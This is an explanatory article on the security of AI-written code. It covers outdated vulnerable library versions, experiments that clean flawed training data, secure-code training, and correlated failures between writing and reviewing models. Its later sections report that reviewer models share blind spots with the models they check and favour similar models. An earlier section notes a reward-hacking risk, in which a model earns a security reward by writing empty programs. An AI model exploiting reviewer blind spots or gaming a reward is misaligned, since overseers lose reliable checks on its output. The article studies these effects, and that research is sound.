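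The team then looked up each release in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. When the models gave versions in comments, 36.7% (Qwen3-30B) to 55.7% (Kimi-K2.5) of the tasks involved at least one release with a known CVE. Depending on the model, 63% to 75% of the vulnerable releases had a flaw rated high or critical. Between 72% and 91% of the CVEs were public before the model's knowledge cutoff.

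These rates don't apply to Python code in general, because the researchers chose only questions about libraries with at least one recorded CVE. A program that uses a vulnerable release also isn't always vulnerable itself, since it may never use the flawed part.

The rates also include releases that the models didn't choose. When a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest one available in February 2026. This probably explains why Django 6.0.1, a recent release of the web framework, tops their list of vulnerable choices. They count it for all ten models, including GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4's cutoff was in August 2025, months before Django 6.0.1 came out, and they report that it never named a release from after its cutoff.

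The results for `requirements.txt` give a rough idea of how much the model's choice of versions matters. GPT-5.4 left out nearly all the version numbers, so the researchers mostly checked the newest releases, and 28.1% of its tasks still involved a known CVE. When it specified versions in comments, the figure was 46.2%. Its choices evidently increased the risk, but always installing the newest release would not have removed it.

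### Why the models chose the same old releases

Across the ten models, 75% of the versions given for `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. For Django REST framework, 73% were 3.14.0, and for NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. Depending on the model, the median release was 9 to 31 months older than the knowledge cutoff.

Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to how version numbers accumulate in public text. People copy a release's number into tutorials, project files and forum answers for years after it comes out. The number of a release from just before the training cutoff has had little time to spread, so next-token training favours older numbers, and picking the most likely tokens makes them even more dominant. Researchers have also had longer to find flaws in older releases, so the numbers that appear most often tend to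 belong to releases with known CVEs.

This explanation is an inference, because the researchers couldn't inspect the training data. It fits the finding that models from competing companies chose the same releases. It also fits the results for the two Qwen3 models, which differ greatly in size but have the same cutoff and chose releases of similar age.

The exact delays are less certain. For six of the ten models, the researchers found the cutoff by prompting the model for it, which is unreliable. Qwen3.5-397B's answer was January 2026, only a month before its release, so the 31-month delay calculated for it is probably too long. Kimi-K2.5's answer was April 2024, almost two years before its release, so its nine-month delay may be too short. For GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is public, the delay was about 16 months.

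The old releases also prevented many programs from running. The researchers gave the models a second set of tasks with automatic tests, again asking them to state library versions in comments. For nine of the ten models, fewer than 20% of the programs passed, mostly because the chosen releases wouldn't install. Some needed `distutils`, which Python removed in version 3.12. On Python 3.10, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed a check for incorrect library calls, compared with 34% on 3.12.

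### Safety instructions and version lists

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to avoid releases with known CVEs. The share of affected tasks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 50.5% to 54.8%.

A similar one-sentence reminder to write secure code in general had worked much better in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, probably because it required less specific knowledge. A model can prevent path traversal by applying the same rule in every program, but to avoid a vulnerable release it has to recall that library's CVEs and work out whether the version is affected. Advisories often give only a range, such as "all versions before 2.32.0", so the number 2.31.0 may never appear next to the warning. No instruction can help a model recall a CVE that became public after its training data ended.

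In another test, the researchers added a list to the prompt with one recommended release for each library. They chose the newest release without a known CVE or, if there was none, the one with the fewest known CVEs. The share of affected tasks fell to between 10.9% and 27.6%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest share, down from 46.2% without the list.

The researchers used the same database to make the list and to check the answers, so some improvement was almost certain. The test mainly shows that the models usually followed the list. Some risk remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release without a CVE and the models sometimes added libraries that weren't on the list.

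The list also made programs more likely to run. On the tasks with automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 7% to 46%. GPT-5.4, which had already chosen releases that usually installed, did not improve. Adding descriptions of the libraries' functions to the prompt made little further difference.

Replacing a vulnerable library release in an existing project can be difficult. Of the 1,289 vulnerable releases that Wang, Wu and colleagues recorded, only 63 had an alternative without a CVE in the same major version, such as another 2.x release for a project that uses 2.1. Projects using the other releases would have to move to a different major version, if a safe one existed. Maintainers often remove deprecated functions in a new major version, so upgrading to fix the vulnerability can break a program that still calls them.

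### Warnings, scanners and reviewing models

Ordinary programming tools can catch many of these problems. When a Python program calls a deprecated function, the library usually prints a warning that names the replacement. The Java compiler reports such calls before the program runs. False alarms are rare in both cases because the library's maintainers have marked the function as deprecated in the library itself.

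Deprecation warnings depend on the installed release. PyTorch 1.8 gives no warning about `torch.lstsq` because its maintainers did not deprecate the function until version 1.9. A Python warning also appears only if the program reaches the call, and by default Python hides its standard deprecation warning unless the call is in the main program file.

A static type checker can find calls to functions that the installed release doesn't have, and it was useful but imprecise in the PinTrace study. Of GPT-5.4's 724 programs, 164 failed the installation or type check, but 59 of those still passed all their tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues put the rate of false alarms at 8.15%, which is a share of all the programs tested, but more than a third of the programs that failed the check were false alarms.

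Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend checking for vulnerable releases with a dependency scanner such as pip-audit, which compares a project's libraries with public vulnerability records. A scanner reliably finds any release in its database, but it can't detect flaws that nobody has reported, and it flags a release even if the program never uses the vulnerable part. It also checks installed libraries or a file such as `requirements.txt`, so it would miss versions given in code comments. GPT-5.4 and most of the other models gave versions far more often in comments.

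It is unclear how well models would do by comparison when reviewing code. None of these studies gave a model finished code and asked it to find outdated calls or vulnerable library versions without telling it what had changed.

The closest test is a self-check by Ashik and colleagues, in which models reviewed their own code before giving a final answer. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, it raised the share of updated programs that ran, from 66.4% to about 74%. The improvement was mostly in tasks with modified or new functions, since the models already used the replacements for deprecated functions nearly every time. With the documentation and the self-check, only 3 of 495 programs for the deprecated-function tasks failed to use the replacement. But the prompt identified the deprecated function and its replacement, which a reviewer would normally have to discover.

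The same study used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each program followed the update, again with the documentation available. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 91.4% of 1,000 programs. However, GPT-5 mini judged that about 89% of all the programs in the study followed the update, so if the sample was typical, a judge that always answered "yes" would have matched the reviewers almost as often.

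The failed safety instruction is the best available evidence on whether a reviewing model would catch vulnerable releases, but it is indirect. Without tools, the reviewing model would need the same facts about versions and CVEs that the models couldn't apply while writing code. It might do better when asked about one specific release, because the question could prompt it to recall an advisory. A reviewing agent that can run pip-audit wouldn't need to recall the CVEs, but it would have to decide to run the scanner. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test agents.

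## Experiments that removed flawed code from the training data

String-joined queries, ECB mode and superseded function names appear both in public repositories and in the code that models write. The models may have learned these flaws from the repositories. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the foundation of model insecurity "lies in pretraining data". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict public text and code.

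Finding the same flaws in a model's training data and its output doesn't prove that the model copied them. A model trained only on sound code might still make the same mistakes.

To test whether flawed training code causes a model to write flawed code, researchers can train two copies of the model with the same settings, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the flawed code, then give both the same requests. If the second copy writes fewer flaws, the removed code probably explains the difference. Ideally, researchers would also train a third copy on the corpus minus an equal amount of randomly chosen code, in case the smaller corpus itself has an effect.

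Ten of the 114 papers that He and colleagues reviewed link vulnerable training code to insecure output. Some are searches of a corpus or counts of flaws in output, which can show that the same flaws appear in both but not that the training code caused them. In others, researchers planted malicious code, which is a different mechanism from learning ordinary mistakes. The review also describes a well-controlled pretraining experiment in which researchers removed code that doesn't compile, rather than code with security flaws, and kept the model's design, the settings and the amount of data the same. The resulting model wrote more correct programs.

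### Training on 4.4 million functions, with and without the flaws

In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues compared two such models at a later stage of training. For training, they used 4.4 million Python functions with written descriptions from The Stack, a public collection of source code. Semgrep, running 686 rules, flagged 4.98% of these functions for quality issues and another 0.84% for syntax errors.

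About a fifth of the functions flagged for quality issues, or roughly 1% of all the functions, had a security problem such as SQL injection or a broken hash function. More than half of the issues were departures from good practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. An earlier study that used PyLint, a stricter checker of coding style, flagged between 39% and 97% of the functions in three other collections, most often for bad indentation and long lines.

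The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one on all 4.4 million functions and the other on the 4.16 million that Semgrep had not flagged. Each model then wrote the same 551,641 functions from descriptions. Semgrep found quality issues in 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's. Cases where only the first model's function was flawed were about six times as common as cases where only the second's was.

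Cleaning the training data hardly affected how often the models' code worked. On the 164 programming problems that OpenAI used to test Codex, the first model solved 51% and the second solved 50%.

Security problems fell less than the headline figures suggest. One function can have several issues, so the table counts individual issues, calculated from the percentages in the paper:

| Type of issue | Trained on all functions | Trained on cleaned functions | Change |
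|---|---|---|---|
| Security | about 5,030 | about 2,760 | −45% |
| Maintainability | about 47,900 | about 13,800 | −71% |
| Good practice | about 18,400 | about 4,600 | −75% |
| Correctness | about 1,880 | about 1,280 | −32% |
| All types | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Security issues fell from about nine per thousand functions to five, which was less than 5% of the total drop. Two-thirds of the drop came from maintainability issues, such as missing parentheses after a function's name, which can break a program but seldom help an attacker. Each model's code had fewer than 50 issues in the category that covers outdated and deprecated libraries, too few to draw a conclusion about deprecated calls.

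Some of the flagged security issues may be harmless. When asked to hash the ID number of a vehicle listing, the first model used MD5, which Semgrep flagged, and the second used SHA-256. If the program only needs a short label for each listing, either hash would work.

### Cleaning and scoring with the same analyser

Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to choose which functions to remove and to count the flaws afterwards. If Semgrep recognised only half of the ways to write an injectable query, the other half would stay in the training data, the model would keep learning them, and Semgrep would miss them again in the output. The count would then fall more steeply than the true number of flaws. The researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's findings by hand and confirmed 97.75% of them, so false alarms are not a serious concern, but this check could not detect flaws that Semgrep missed. A second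 analyser, or attacks on the running programs, could have caught some of those flaws.

The researchers also cleaned only the data for the last stage of training. DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from two trillion tokens, mostly code, and they had no access to that corpus. Before the extra training, the model's answers to the same requests contained about 5,150 security issues. Training on all the functions left this number almost unchanged, while training on the cleaned functions nearly halved it. Some of the remaining issues may come from patterns the model learned in pretraining.

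The effect of cleaning an entire corpus is therefore hard to predict. It could be larger, because the model would never be trained on the flaws that the analyser recognises, or smaller, because the last examples in training may influence a model more than earlier ones.

The experiment covers one small model, one language and short functions, with one training run per dataset. Still, the two trained versions differed in little besides the flagged code in their training data, so the result is good evidence that flawed examples cause part of the flawed output.

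The researchers didn't test whether cleaning the training data made the model worse at finding flaws in existing code. A model that reviews code has to recognise injectable queries, and removing them from the training data could make it worse at this.

### Five requests and one usable comparison

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, drew a similar conclusion from far less evidence. They started with 113,811 Python functions from GitHub and removed the 6% that Bandit flagged. They then trained one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on the full set and another on the filtered set.

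Each model received five requests that invite an insecure answer, such as to encrypt text or run a shell command. Each request was submitted three times, but the answers were identical, which left only five different outputs per model. Most of these outputs didn't work. When asked to run a shell command, the model trained on all the functions repeated the same two lines 54 times, and its code never ran a command.

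Only the database request produced code complete enough to judge. The model trained on all the functions inserted the username into the query string. The one trained on the cleaned set used placeholders, although its query repeated the same condition many times. If both models had been equally likely to write either form, this result would have occurred one time in four. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak but report in the abstract that cleaning the data led to fewer security issues.

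### Fixed bugs that remain in The Stack v2

An analyser can remove only the flaws that its rules describe. Version histories provide another way to find flawed code, because they keep the code from before and after each bug fix.

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) used these histories to examine The Stack v2, a later version of the collection that Improta and colleagues used. StarCoder2, one of the models tested on deprecated calls, was trained on it. The researchers looked up a fingerprint of each file's contents in World of Code, an archive of the histories of nearly all public projects. When a later change had replaced that exact version of the file, they counted the old version as buggy if the message attached to the change contained words such as "fix" or "bug", and as vulnerable if it mentioned a CVE number.

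The full collection contains 583 million file versions, 17% of which had a newer version. The smaller set, whose makers removed duplicates and low-quality files, contains 87 million, 10% of which had a newer version. About one in seven of those updates was a bug fix. In the smaller set, the researchers found 19,944 file versions that were later changed to fix a known vulnerability, covering 6,947 CVEs.

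Old versions survive partly because programmers copy files between projects. Suppose one project publishes a flawed file in 2017, a second project copies it, and only the first project fixes it in 2019. A collection built in 2024 can contain both versions. Removing near-duplicates doesn't necessarily help. The versions may differ by only a few lines, like the file servers before and after their patches, so a program that keeps one without checking the dates may keep the flawed one. Most of the fixes had also been available for years. Half of the updates to files in the collection dated from before about June 2020, roughly four years before the collection came out.

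The 19,944 vulnerable versions make up only about one in 4,400 of the files in the smaller set. The true share is almost certainly higher, since the method finds a flaw only if someone reported it, fixed it and named the CVE in the commit message. More than half of the files had no earlier or later version, so their histories can't reveal any flaws. For example, an abandoned copy of the 2010 file server would pass this check. The method also flags some files wrongly, because a change that mentions a CVE may alter files that were never vulnerable.

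Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing each old version of a file with its successor, which would keep the corpus the same size and correct flaws that no analyser has a rule for. They didn't train a model on the updated files, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence of how much the old versions affect a model's output.

### Training models to write secure code

Developers may not have to clean the pretraining corpus if they can change the model's behavior afterwards. Improta and colleagues trained a model on cleaned functions after it had been pretrained on an uncleaned corpus, and this nearly halved the security issues in the code it generated. The result supports both changing the model after pretraining and using clean data.

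SVEN, an early method that He and Vechev published in 2023, trained a small add-on using pairs of programs from before and after a security fix, and left the model's own parameters unchanged. With it, the share of secure programs from a 2.7-billion-parameter model rose from 59% to 92% on the researchers' own test tasks. In one comparison that He and colleagues describe, training on hand-checked pairs produced more secure and more correct code than training on an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

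*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes SafeCoder, a method that adds security examples to the ordinary training that teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers could verify a security fix in only 4.9% of the code changes they analysed, and after cleaning they had 465 good examples. They combined these with existing ones to make 1,268, which they used alongside 33,000 ordinary coding examples. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues put SafeCoder's improvement in security at about 30%. They report a further gain of up to 25.2% for ProSec, a later method that uses artificially generated examples of common weaknesses.

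In a 2026 experiment, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with three ways of wording the prompt. They report that fine-tuning worked best, reducing weaknesses by about 80% on average, but they had trained the models on secure answers to the same ten scenarios that they used in the test. The result shows that models can learn those answers, but it doesn't show that they would avoid the same weaknesses in a different program. All four methods eliminated SQL injection. Missing limits on how often users can send requests and poor checks on user input were much harder to correct.

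*SecPI* (2026) generated training answers with a prompt that asked for secure code, then trained reasoning models to respond in the same way without the prompt. The share of secure code rose even when none of the training tasks involved security. This suggests that the training mostly taught the models to apply security knowledge they already had, in line with Lu and colleagues' cryptography experiments.

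In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and receives a score for each. This doesn't require a set of ideal answers, but the scoring must not reward insecure programs. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a second model to decide whether each program is vulnerable. An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so a model could learn to earn the reward by writing nothing. To prevent this, the paper also compares each program's length and structure with those of the original model's output, and penalises secure programs that are too short to be useful.

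The comparison has its own drawback, because a proper fix sometimes requires a very different program. Also, if the judging model fails to detect a type of flaw, training will reward programs that contain it, and the writing model may produce more of them.

In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), 60% of the score came from unit tests and 40% from Bandit. Bandit found no flaws in any program from the pilot test, so every program received full marks for security. Because those marks were all the same, the model could learn nothing about security from them, and the pilot can't show whether the method works.

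All these methods take computing time, and the extra training can damage a model's other abilities, as it did when researchers trained models to unlearn deprecated calls.

### AI-written code returning to public repositories

Models now write much of the code that later models will learn from. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate from *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) that AI wrote 29–30% of the Python functions by American contributors to GitHub at the end of 2024, well before agents opened as many pull requests as they do today.

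In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) examined 7,703 public files whose authors had labelled them as AI-written, and found an identifiable weakness in 12.1%. More than 90% of the files came from ChatGPT, and people who label such files may not be typical of those who use AI to write code.

For May 2025 to late March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 CVEs that AI-written code introduced. The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The amount of AI-written code also grew over those months, so the rise doesn't mean the code became less secure.

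Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, report that nearly identical insecure snippets appear in unrelated projects, and suggest that shared models are spreading them. Their evidence depends on a program that classifies code as AI-written or human-written, and it was right only 72% of the time. Its published error rates imply that it would label about 29% of human-written files as AI-written. They report AI shares of 25% to 45%, depending on the programming language, so people may have written many of the files attributed to AI.

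This uncertainty also makes AI-written code hard to filter out of a corpus. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used a more reliable method, identifying AI-written changes by explicit marks such as an agent's name in the author field, and found such changes in 6,699 repositories. But this method misses code that a programmer pasted from a chatbot without saying so.

AI also contributes fixes to public code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found direct signs of AI involvement in the fixes for 448 published security advisories. These fixes could improve later training data if it includes the fixed versions and leaves out the old ones.

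Researchers have also tested what happens when models learn from other models' code, though only in an extreme form. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) trained ten generations of a code model, each on the output of the one before, and the results grew steadily worse. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), Song, Cai and Zhao added a review step. In each of five rounds, a small model wrote programs, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on those.

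Review changes the training data by letting some kinds of code through more often than others. Suppose that 70% of a model's database queries join strings and 30% use placeholders. If a reviewer accepts 30% of the first kind and 90% of the second, the share of string-joined queries among the accepted ones is

(0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 44%

If the reviewer accepts both kinds equally often, the share stays at 70% no matter how strict the reviewer is. Song and colleagues prove more generally that when a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, training on the code it approves is equivalent to training with no review.

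The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on two sets of programming problems. In the self-review version, the model scored its own programs and kept the highest-scoring quarter.

| Review rule | First set solved | Second set solved | Selected programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 45.1% | 69.8% | – |
| No review | 4.9% | 8.5% | 33.4% |
| Program must compile | 10.4% | 14.8% | 89.8% |
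| Self-review | 14.6% | 8.2% | 32.0% |

All four models that Song and colleagues tested ended far below their starting scores under every rule. The researchers recommend checks that don't depend on the model. The last column supports this recommendation, because self-review selected no more working programs than no review did. The final scores support it less clearly. Self-review gave the best result for three of the four models on a harder version of the first set, but it sometimes did worse than no review on the second set.

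Real training data differs from this loop because it still includes a great deal of human code, and because developers test and correct much of what AI writes before publishing it. The experiment also measured whether programs worked, not whether they were secure.

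## When the writing model and the reviewing model fail together

Suppose a writing model puts a security flaw in 26% of its programs, and a reviewing model misses 24% of flaws. If the reviewer is no more likely to miss the writer's flaws than any others, about 6% of the programs (26% × 24%) will end up with a flaw that neither model caught. The true figure may be higher, because both models trained on the same public code and because some tasks are harder than others for any writer and any reviewer.

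### The escape rate

The mathematics of shared failure predates language models. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied a method in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer is used. Engineers hoped that people working separately would make mistakes independently.

Eckhardt and Lee gave each input a difficulty θ, the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs (E stands for the average), the probability that both fail is

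E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The second, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and is never negative. Programs written by people who had no contact with each other will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, unless practically every input is equally hard.

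Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a writing model and a reviewing model. For each task, *b* is the probability that the writer introduces a flaw, and *t* is the probability that the reviewer misses it. The escape rate is the share of tasks that end with a flaw the reviewer has missed. If nothing else links the two failures on a given task, it is

E[*bt*] = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

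The covariance is positive when the tasks that trip up the writer also tend to trip up the reviewer. In the example below, a fifth of the tasks are hard for both:

| Tasks | Share | Writer introduces a flaw | Reviewer misses it | Flaw escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Other | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 26% | 24% | 15.2% |

The averages are 26% and 24%, as in the opening example, but the escape rate is 15.2% instead of 6.2%. The covariance accounts for the difference of nine percentage points, and about 95% of the escaped flaws come from the hard tasks.

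A different reviewer might miss 10% of flaws in the hard tasks and 27.5% in the others. Its average miss rate is still 24%, but only 4% of the tasks now end with an escaped flaw. This is lower than the rate under independence, because the new reviewer is best at catching flaws in the hard tasks, where the writer is most likely to make them. Eckhardt and Lee's model doesn't allow this because its programmers all come from one population, but a writer and a reviewer can have different weaknesses.

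### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes measuring how far a pair of models departs from independence:

coincident-failure ratio = observed escape rate ÷ (writer's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate)

A ratio of 1 means the two models fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail on the same cases. For the first pair above, the ratio is 15.2 ÷ 6.2, or about 2.4. Put another way, the reviewer misses 58% of the flaws this writer produces, compared with 24% of flaws spread evenly over the tasks.

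Researchers have to measure the miss rate in the formula on a separate set of programs, with flaws that the writer didn't produce. If they used the writer's own flaws, the denominator would equal the observed escape rate, and the ratio would always be 1. The choice of set strongly affects the result. With the same two models, the ratio would be 5.8 if all the planted flaws were in easy tasks and 0.7 if they were all in hard ones. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of flaw, which reduces this problem, and measuring it again whenever either model changes.

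A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the review is good, because a reviewer that approves everything misses 100% of flaws, whoever wrote them, and so also has a ratio of 1. A reviewer that misses 80% of planted flaws can't have a ratio above 1.25, because it can miss at most 100% of the writer's flaws.

Ghanem expects a shared training corpus to raise the ratio, because a model that tends to write a pattern also treats it as normal and is unlikely to flag it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about a writer and a reviewer from the same model family, which it calls "two samples from the same prior". It adds that a reviewer without a separate specification can check the code only against the code itself.

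Both arguments depend on a model judging code by how readily it would write that code. Models don't always do so. GPT-4, for example, once used MD5 in its code but recommended SHA-256 in the explanation. Ghanem reports no experiment and presents the claim as a hypothesis. It would be wrong if models with the same origins had ratios indistinguishable from 1. Under the hypothesis, the ratio should be highest for flaws that depend on what a program is supposed to do, and lower for those with a recognisable form.

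### Twenty-seven student programs

By the mid-1980s, engineers already relied on separately written programs. The flap controls of the Airbus A310, for instance, ran two and compared their results. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. To do so, it checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on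 the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right result on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the expected number of about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

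Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis involved students from both universities.

Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, or because people share misconceptions. They didn't blame the specification, which they had corrected after problems in an earlier experiment. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch most random slips, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones that programmers have in common. The same could happen with AI-written code that has passed its tests before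 review.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 23 models across five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| Result on a million inputs | Students | Coding agents |
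|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail by chance | about 126 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents' mistakes were more varied, because the calculation counts an input the same whether two programs fail on it or 18, and so understates how widely the agents shared a mistake. The result also depends on which programs are included. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 shared failures, where fewer than three would be expected if failures were independent.

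One mistake accounts for most of the shared failures. Two of the 15 conditions require finding the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would incorrectly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Different agents wrote those programs, which included all three languages.

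Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, though their detailed findings point mainly to difficulty. The description of the circle is clear, and they found a real ambiguity only in two conditions about angles, which some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro implemented differently from the reference program.

The models' shared training data could have contributed. The formula for a circle through three points appears in many textbooks and code examples, and the models may have learned from public code to use it here. But the students, working from the same specification, also shared mistakes in geometry, and they hadn't learned from GitHub. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible influence, along with the shared specification and the fact that some of the models are related. Their experiment can't separate these causes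 because it didn't compare models trained with and without particular code.

Combining the programs helped despite the shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million, but voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

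Voting also differs from code review because each program in the vote comes from a separate attempt at the task. A reviewer starts from the writer's solution, which could help it find a mistake or lead it to accept the same wrong approach.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification with one common mistake is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs.

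For each pair of programs, the study counted the tests that both failed. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they would share an average of 4 × 5 ÷ 10 = 2 failures by chance. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, compared with 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

Differences in test difficulty again explain some of this. The calculation assumes all the tests are equally hard, so a few hard tests would make programs fail together more often than it predicts, even if their authors shared no misconception. The researchers analysed ordinary inputs and edge cases separately to reduce this effect, but difficulty still varies within each group.

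With three programs, majority voting gave 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. With five, it gave 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt, but no combination of two models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had a reliability of 0.98 on its own and 0.97 when combined with GPT-4.1-mini.

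Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, many programs repeated a step as many times as the input specified instead of calculating the answer directly, and they all ran out of time on large inputs. For another, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Test results can therefore make programs look more independent than they are.

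The problems date from 2021 or earlier, so some models may have seen solutions in training. The researchers doubt that memorised solutions explain the shared failures, because the strongest models had the least in common with the others, whereas memorisation should have made them the most alike. This is a reasonable argument against models reciting whole solutions, but it applies less to common habits, such as using a familiar but slow method, which models could also learn from public code.

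### Shared wrong answers in quizzes

The largest measurements of shared errors come from multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark automatically. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses model answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
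|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies.

These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong. The chance figures also hold only if every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, but exam writers try to include plausible wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key could make accurate models look especially alike, because they would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

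Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities that each model gives to all the options, not just its top choice.

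Across 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions, which suggests that pretraining data may not be the only cause.

This trend is the opposite of the one in the contest problems, where stronger models had less in common with other models. The studies used different tasks and measures, so neither result reliably predicts how similar future reviewing models will be.

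Goel and colleagues also ran a test closer to code review, in which nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

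Kim and colleagues found that when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others, less accurate models scored too high, because a shared mistake counted as a correct answer. A reviewer that works out its own solution and compares it with the writer's could approve flawed code in the same way.

### How much of shared error is correlation

Two reviewers can miss the same flaw because both miss many flaws. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) separated this effect from correlation between the models' errors. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether the same claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. That rate is the product of the two models' error rates plus a covariance, as in the escape-rate formula.

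The researchers took each model's verdict from its yes-or-no answer, which they adjusted because the models answered "yes" too often. They also measured it with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

| Source of the verdict | Expected under independence | Added by correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
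| Probe | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

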